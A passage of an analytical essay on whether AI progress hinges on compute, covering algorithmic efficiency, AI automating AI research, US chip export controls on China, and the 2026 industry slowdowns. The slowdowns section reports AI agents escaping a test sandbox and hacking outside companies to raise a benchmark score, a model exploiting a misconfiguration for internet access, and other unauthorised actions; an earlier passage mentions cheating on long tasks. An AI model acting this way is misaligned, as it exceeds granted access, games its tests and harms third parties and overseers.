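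Taxes, planning rules and restrictions on chip sales all affect how much compute is profitable to buy, so the growth in compute was not inevitable just because it was profitable. A few companies also make most advanced chips, so governments can affect the supply more easily than they could stop scientists from having an idea.

### How algorithmic gains depend on scale

Limiting compute would matter less if better algorithms could make up for the shortfall. Whitfill and colleagues use their estimate of ε to calculate that algorithmic efficiency has risen about 3.5-fold a year, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. The 3.5-fold figure agrees with an earlier estimate from a different method.

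Some of this progress may be due to growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier researchers had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same result. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7-fold.

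The gain from the transformer, however, grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one that took larger training runs. The researchers extended this pattern to the much larger training runs of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text, both of which improve efficiency more in larger training runs.

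Suppose an invention makes small training runs 10 times as efficient and runs a thousand times larger 100 times as efficient. Researchers get only the tenfold gain until compute grows, and then measured efficiency rises even if nobody invents anything else. A chart of efficiency against the date would not show that the rise came from larger training runs. One of the paper's headings is "Compute (Not Time) May Explain Most Algorithmic Progress".

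If this is right, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress, because companies could run fewer experiments to find new ideas and would gain less from the ideas they already had. The main weakness of this argument is that it extrapolates from small models. The largest transformers that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest Llama 3.1 model has about 14,000 times as many.

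Gundlach and colleagues also studied only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to write code and solve problems. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, does not depend on this later stage. Progress in reinforcement learning could therefore depend on compute differently.

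### Progress has outrun the 2025 projections

The new projections were soon out of date. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from then on, it would have reached 40 hours, a working week, in January 2028. By Faisal's account of METR's latest results, it reached 40 hours by November 2026, about 14 months earlier. In January 2026 Cotra, who had allowed for some acceleration, gave only about a one-in-five chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year.

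If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one month in mid-2027, whereas Whitfill and colleagues projected 2029 even without a slowdown in compute. Measurement error is unlikely to account for the difference. If the one-week figure were too high by a factor of 2.3, AI would reach the one-month horizon only about four months later. Cheating is another source of error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes.

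If each doubling of AI time horizons takes the same multiple of compute, the fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 required compute growth to rise from 5-fold a year to about 23-fold. According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. Experimental compute may have grown faster, but companies publish little about it. Unless experimental compute grew enormously, something other than total compute sped up progress.

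Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause of the earlier part of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the pace of its capabilities index to April 2024, and a 40% increase in the growth of time horizons to October 2024. Both roughly coincide with the first reasoning models and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning initially used a small share of companies' compute, so they could expand it much faster than their total compute. They can't keep doing that once reinforcement learning uses a large share, so part of the acceleration may be temporary.

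The time horizon data alone do not show whether progress sped up again in 2026. METR's fit to the data since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within that range. The evidence for a second acceleration comes mostly from inside the companies.

### How much AI research AI now does

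Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Amodei has reasons to say this, as a chief executive about to sell shares to the public. But METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic after 11 weeks of interviews and access to internal data. It also thought Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

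Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It was much less sure how much AI had contributed, and thought that other factors had mattered more than AI in late 2025.

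Companies have begun to measure AI's contribution directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where compute goes. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that this share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and grouped them by type. Claude then studied how staff did each type of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated it. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully on its own.

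Claude rated its own role, which is awkward, but tests with fixed goals also show rapid improvement. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic describes asking each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People still did better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

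METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. But METR's researchers understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

### From faster work to faster progress

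Faster work does not speed up progress by the same amount. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspected that the true figure was somewhat lower, and estimated that its staff's productivity would have to rise roughly ten times more than it had before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees, and guesses that making research labour 5 times as fast would be enough to double progress.

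They disagree about how often researchers have to wait for chips. Suppose a project takes four weeks of human work and six weeks of computer time. If people work 4 times as fast, the project takes seven weeks instead of ten. Even if they work infinitely fast, it takes six. If the project needs eight weeks of human work and only two of computer time, the same fourfold speed-up cuts the total from ten weeks to four, so progress is 2.5 times as fast.

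METR's later estimate supports Redwood's view, since on Anthropic's assumptions doubling the pace would take an enormous rise in productivity. The comparison is rough, because METR measured test scores and most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers. METR also found no bottleneck in compute or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But it was studying a company that could keep buying chips, so we can't infer from this finding what would happen if a policy restricted the supply of chips.

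### Could software improve without more chips?

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their theory rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more compute. Its main version leaves out research labour, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers would make no difference. They say the theory should apply only until such a singularity begins.

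Their version with researchers can be extended to cover this case. Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour then depends on how many chips run the AI researchers and how efficiently they run, so it grows at the rate g(K) + g(A). Let α be the weight of labour in research. Substituting this growth rate and solving for the growth of algorithmic efficiency gives

g(A) = (λ/β)·g(K) / (1 − α·λ/β)

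With the estimates for OpenAI, α is 0.67 and λ/β is 0.95, so α·λ/β is about 0.64. Time horizons would then grow a little more than twice as fast as they would with human researchers and the same growth in compute. That is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, but the match may be a coincidence, since AI does not yet do all the research at Anthropic.

In this calculation, progress is faster but still proportional to the growth of compute, so halving g(K) would still halve the growth of time horizons. This is because AI researchers need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. Unlike with human researchers, a limit on compute would therefore restrict the number of researchers as well as their experiments.

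If α·λ/β reaches 1, the denominator is zero and there is no steady rate of growth. Algorithms then improve faster and faster, even with a fixed number of chips. With α at 0.67, this happens if λ/β is about 1.5 instead of 0.95, and the estimates are too rough to exclude that. In that case, limiting chips would slow the acceleration but not prevent it. However, the calculation assumes that more labour can always partly replace missing experiments. If only large training runs can settle some questions, this acceleration is less likely without more compute.

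### Slowdowns gain less time when progress is fast

A slowdown may have the same proportional effect as in 2025, but the delay in months is shorter. Going from a one-week to a one-month time horizon takes about two doublings. Halving the growth rate would delay that milestone by about 14 months if each doubling takes seven months, but by about seven months if each takes 3.6 months.

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If the growth rate were half of today's, the delay would reach a full year only when the horizon had grown tenfold, from one week to ten weeks. A government that wanted a year's delay sooner would have to slow progress by more than half, or require companies to wait before training stronger models.

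The failed dates show that the pace of progress depends on more than compute, but not that companies could keep up that pace with much less compute. No leading American company has yet had to go for years with slower growth in compute. Chinese companies subject to American chip controls have come closest.

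## US chip export controls and China's AI models

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit how much computing power China can use for AI. No government has intervened on a larger scale in any input to AI. If progress depends on compute as closely as Whitfill and colleagues argue, the controls should have hurt Chinese developers, yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. Determinists can call this a failed policy, and supporters can reply that China would have caught up without the controls. Both positions depend on how good Chinese models would have been if the controls had never been imposed.

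### Rules, permissions and smuggling

The first US rules on AI chips barred sales to China of chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, designed slower versions that fell just within the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export them. The US government lifted that restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

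Since then the US has loosened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* calls the arrangement "revenue-for-access" because the US Treasury takes a 25% cut.

Smugglers supplied China with some of the chips that the rules banned. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total through 2025 had the computing capacity of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, which Epoch scaled up by guessing what share of smuggling is detected. It made a separate estimate from the number of grey-market dealers in China and how much each one sells. The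 two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, which are reassuringly close, though both depend heavily on guesses. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had long denied this and had never admitted it in public before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). One of the largest alleged smuggling cases involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling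 to the company in June 2025, after inspections at which, Huang said, "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a smuggler.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chinese companies may generally rent chips in foreign data centres, so this is more a gap in the rules than a breach of them.

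### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

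Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best proprietary models, whose weights companies do not release. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough substitute for comparing Chinese and US models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long before each open model's release a public proprietary model had first matched its score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on task length.

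| Model | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 2023–2025 average | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 | May 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |

Raschka's figures suggest that China is catching up, but other measures don't. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag of open models has risen from three months to four. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out.

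The choice of test matters a great deal. The same analysis found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. CAISI's tests included two such benchmarks, which may help explain its larger figure. In a joint American and British government test of hacking ability in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. (Moonshot then removed cyberattack material from its next model's training data, so later hacking scores partly measure that decision.)

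Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3% in October. These figures are hard to interpret because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. China Daily is also a state newspaper, which gives it a reason to favor a small gap. CAISI could be biased in the opposite direction, since its parent agency, NIST, counts it as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI.

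Even a lag measured in months can mislead, because new models come out at intervals. The lag drops on the day of a Chinese release and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, though neither it nor the American model it matched had changed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' models and compare the lines.

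The lag in months also shrinks when all developers speed up, even if Chinese models stay just as far behind in what they can do. Mozilla's figure implies that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. A developer needs 5.6 months to make up that difference if time horizons double every seven months, but only 2.9 months if they double every 3.6 months.

### What the shares of compute imply

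The two countries are much further apart in chips than in their models' test scores. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

We can convert the ratio into time. If compute grows fivefold a year, as frontier training compute has, then a country with 1/R of America's compute has what America had

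12 × ln(R) / ln(5) months

earlier. With R at 7.2, that is about 15 months. If Chinese developers used their chips exactly as American ones do, and learned nothing from American work, their models should trail by about 15 months.

A steady gap is also weak evidence that the controls failed. In the formula, R and the lag stay the same as long as compute grows equally fast in both countries, so the controls could keep China more than a year behind in compute without the gap ever widening. The gap would widen only if China's compute grew more slowly than America's. If compute grew threefold a year in China and fivefold in America, the lag would increase by almost four months every year.

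Smuggling added 660,000 H100-equivalents to the about 1.2 million that China had from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025, raising its total by about 55%. By the same formula, the smuggled chips were worth about three months. Epoch's full range for smuggling gives two to six months.

The measured lags are mostly well below 15 months, so Chinese developers must be making up much of the difference in some other way. But national totals may overstate the American advantage in research, because they include chips that companies use to serve customers. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so American companies may need a larger share of their chips for customers.

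### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to a smaller training run. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Chinese technology leaders generally played down hopes of a quick victory, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

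A company that is behind has an obvious reason to blame a chip shortage. Still, Lin's complaint is specific, and it fits the theory that experiments need chips as much as training does. So many developers would probably not complain about controls that made no difference to them. But their complaints may show only that the controls slowed Chinese developers, with little indication of how many months they lost.

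### Did the controls slow China, do little, or help it?

Suppose Chinese models trail US models by seven months. Without the controls, the gap might have been two months, which would mean the controls set China back by five. It might have been seven months anyway. Or it might have been nine, because Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia and never learned to manage with less. The observed capability trend would be the same in all three cases.

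| Effect of the controls | Lag without them | What we should see | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held China back | Shorter | Lag shrinks if large legal sales resume and grows if smuggling stops | Lag is much shorter than chip shares imply |
| Did little | About the same | Lag doesn't respond to sales or enforcement | Developers complain of shortages |
| Spurred China on | Longer, at least eventually | Chinese chips take a growing share of world compute | Huawei's output is tiny and may fall further behind |

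The best evidence that the controls held China back is the amount of compute they kept out. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for keeping the controls partly because it calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Deliveries on that scale would also test whether the controls held China back, because they should noticeably shorten its lag within a year or two. But in April, Epoch was still uncertain how much the new permissions had increased legal shipments.

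A comparison with an American company lends some support to the view that the controls did little. Amazon has far better access to chips than any Chinese company, and in December 2026 it released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier, nearly three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. Evidently a developer can trail by half a year without being subject to export controls. One model is weak evidence for anything more, since Amazon may have held back its best work or started late.

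Epoch's comparison of the US and China begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it provides no measurement from before the policy. Studies of the Clean Air Act could check whether dirty and clean counties had been on parallel trends beforehand, but there is almost no earlier data for a similar check on the two countries. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also changed the whole industry within weeks of the first controls.

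The claim that the controls helped China has two parts that deserve different verdicts. One concerns chips, where China has certainly made progress. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

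The quantities are small, though. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre and about an eighth of what smugglers brought in. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. It calculates that by then Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable memory and get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Chinese chips also run on software that Epoch AI calls bug-prone and poorly documented, so developers still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

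Greater efficiency is the more plausible benefit of the controls for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 used about as much compute as gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and scored nearly six points higher on Epoch's index. Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 Thinking model in 2025 with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and it scored 145 against GPT-4's 126, though this comparison is less fair because methods had improved across the industry since GPT-4. DeepSeek V4 was also cheaper to run than a comparable small American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. Chinese developers may have become more efficient because they were short of chips. The results are equally consistent with good engineers finding the same savings anyway, in which case they would now be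 ahead if they had had more chips.

The Chinese government had also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it restricted Nvidia's H20 chip after the US allowed it. Some of Huawei's growth therefore results from Chinese policy. The US controls may well have made that policy easier to defend within China, but nobody can say how much of the policy they caused.

### Leaks, stockpiles and copying

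Smuggling and foreign data centres weaken the controls, so a study that found no effect might only show that nobody enforced them. A drug trial would have the same problem if a third of the placebo group had secretly bought the drug. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips excludes rented ones. Epoch doubts that smuggling could ever supply the millions of chips needed to come close to American companies, but it may have been enough to keep a few good laboratories going.

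Stockpiles can delay the effect of export controls. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and the Commerce Department banned its export to China in October 2023. R1's success, which persuaded many people in January 2025 that the controls had failed, is therefore evidence about the looser 2022 rules. Huawei likewise built many of its chips with foreign parts and memory that it had obtained before the rules tightened or in spite of them. As these stocks run out, the controls could have more effect.

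The hardest complication in judging the controls is that Chinese laboratories may be learning from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on many answers collected from a stronger one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic blames distillation, along with smuggling and foreign data centres, for Chinese laboratories remaining close to the frontier. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation, but distillation does work and would partly explain why the gap isn't larger.

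If distillation is important, the gap mostly measures how quickly Chinese developers can copy. Developers who copy can stay four months behind with few chips, but they can't overtake the leader, and they slow down when the leader does. That would make the United States a poor comparison group for China. A pause in America could slow progress in both countries without changing the gap, and anyone looking only at the gap would conclude that the pause had no effect.

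### Spinning machines and encryption

Barnett and colleagues cite two older export controls as evidence that such measures fail. In 1719 Britain began to punish people who recruited its skilled workers for foreign employers, and in 1774 it banned exports of cotton and linen machinery. People got around both measures. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, left for America in 1789, and had machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely in 1824 and ended the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

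Americans did get Arkwright's machine working, but 21 years after he patented it in 1769. The ban may have caused some of that delay, but so may a war, a shortage of mechanics, and cheap British cloth that made a local mill a poor investment. The example supports the claim that technology arrives eventually, but it provides very little evidence about whether a ban can postpone it.

Strong encryption is a better example for the determinists. In the early 1990s American law treated it as a munition, and companies could generally export software only with short, 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days. PGP, a free program with much stronger encryption, had been on the internet since 1991. Supporters later printed its code in books, which the rules did not cover, and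 others scanned the pages abroad. Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers, but in the most famous case it investigated PGP's author, Philip Zimmermann, and dropped the investigation in 1996 without bringing charges.

They also date the collapse too early. The government's 1993 plan for a chip with a built-in back door failed within five years, but the government didn't lift most of its limits on exporting encryption until 2000. Until then, millions of people abroad used browsers with weak encryption. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them. The rules failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it, but they made ordinary internet users less safe for two decades.

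### How a chip differs from a design

Smuggling gives China only as many chips as smugglers bring in, whereas one smuggled copy of the encryption program PGP was enough for the whole world because anyone could duplicate it for free. Chinese buyers have spent billions of dollars on smuggled hardware, which by Epoch's central estimate totaled about 3% of the world's AI compute.

Chips also lose their value quickly, whereas encryption that was strong in 1995 remained useful for years without new deliveries. If the compute needed to train a leading model grows fivefold a year, a stockpile big enough to train one today will be a fifth of the necessary size next year. Smugglers therefore have to keep increasing their deliveries for their customers to keep up.

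Britain's machines fall in between. Each country needed its own, but a good mechanic who remembered the design could build one from wood and iron. Making an advanced chip takes far more than knowing how it works. It requires a factory full of equipment from a handful of companies, most of them in countries allied with the United States, which is why the US government began restricting chipmaking equipment in 2019, three years before it restricted the chips. Chips are closer to enriched uranium than to software in how hard they are to make, but they are also an ordinary commercial product that companies ship by the million, and a customer in Shanghai can remotely use one in Malaysia.

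The models trained on these chips are software, however. Once Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone could copy them as freely as the encryption program PGP. Export controls on chips can limit how many such models China trains, how soon it trains them, and how many customers it can serve with them, but they can't recall a model that is already public. The encryption precedent is therefore a much better argument against trying to ban published models than against rationing the chips used to train them.

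## The AI slowdowns of 2026

The United States designed its chip controls to slow a rival. In the second half of 2026, the leading American AI companies also slowed parts of their own work, for between 11 days and about six weeks, and asked the government to help them slow further. It is hard to tell from these pauses whether deliberate restraint can change the capability trend, because they were short, most covered only one stage of the work, and public charts show the results late or not at all.

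### What the companies did, and why

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training stronger models if their abilities outran its safety controls, Firstpost reported. By June, however, it was writing that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", meaning work on the most capable models at any given time. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, noted that investors had just valued the company at $965 billion.

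On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) quotes their statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they are asking to prepare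 for a slowdown, not to begin one.

OpenAI was the first company to announce a pause. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. Engineers used the time to attack and strengthen the company's research environments and to extend its monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped work in some training environments, after Claude had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams.

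OpenAI's second pause was wider. From September 20 to October 1, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During those 11 days it also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that when training resumed, frontier models had to be trained without internet access.

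Anthropic took its next steps without an accident to prompt them. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

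Some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer pauses. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who asked whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story" and hoped that companies would act before an accident next time. The timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack caused the pauses instead. OpenAI restricted its research models immediately after the attack, and within two days of the letter's publication Altman had said that the attack forced the company to pause training. The letter asked Washington to help build new tools, and it could hardly have had that effect so quickly. It may have made the later pauses easier to defend, and Anthropic's six-week delay is the most likely example.

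### Amodei's change of view

In 2025 Amodei argued that people could steer AI but not stop it. By September 2026 he also wanted companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

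The calls for a pause in 2023 did not persuade him, because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any significant degree, so studying them for such dangers was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate. On this view, a month of delay is much more useful in 2026 than it was in 2023, and it is consistent to have opposed a pause then and to support one now.

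In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to doubt the third.

The same essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their frontier models, submit to outside testing and give evaluators roughly the access of an employee. The government could block the training or release of a model that endangered the public. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. This delay is meant to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor before people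 have understood it.

Amodei's position no longer includes any claim that policy cannot change timing. He calls a complete halt infeasible, and the main obstacle he sees is political, because other countries would continue.

### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would have American companies resume only if the Chinese government were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China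 is much shorter than that, so slowing down at home cannot be enough.

Lifland would also rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research than block models that cross a danger threshold. Inspectors can count chips, but risk assessment is so immature that every decision to block a model could be disputed.

Others oppose any such rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In October 2025, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. Some of Amodei's proposals would be easier for a large company to afford, but they would apply mainly to the few companies that train frontier models.

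Jensen Huang made his best-known criticism of Amodei in June 2025, before the slowdowns. He told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang argued that people make a technology safe by developing it in the open. His company sells AI chips, so a slowdown would hurt its sales.

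Both men warn that regulation would hold American companies back, so neither thinks the timing of AI progress is fixed.

The Chinese response has been limited. Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline helps each side learn of accidents and doesn't slow AI development in either country. Chinese companies kept developing AI, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about five weeks after OpenAI resumed training. Chinese leaders also have reason to be suspicious of Amodei's terms. He wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls, so China would have to slow down while it is behind and still faces the main obstacle to catching up.

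### Could six weeks show on the chart?

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is much less substantial on a graph. If a pause delays capability by d months and the time horizon doubles every T months, the horizon afterwards is this share of what the trend predicted:

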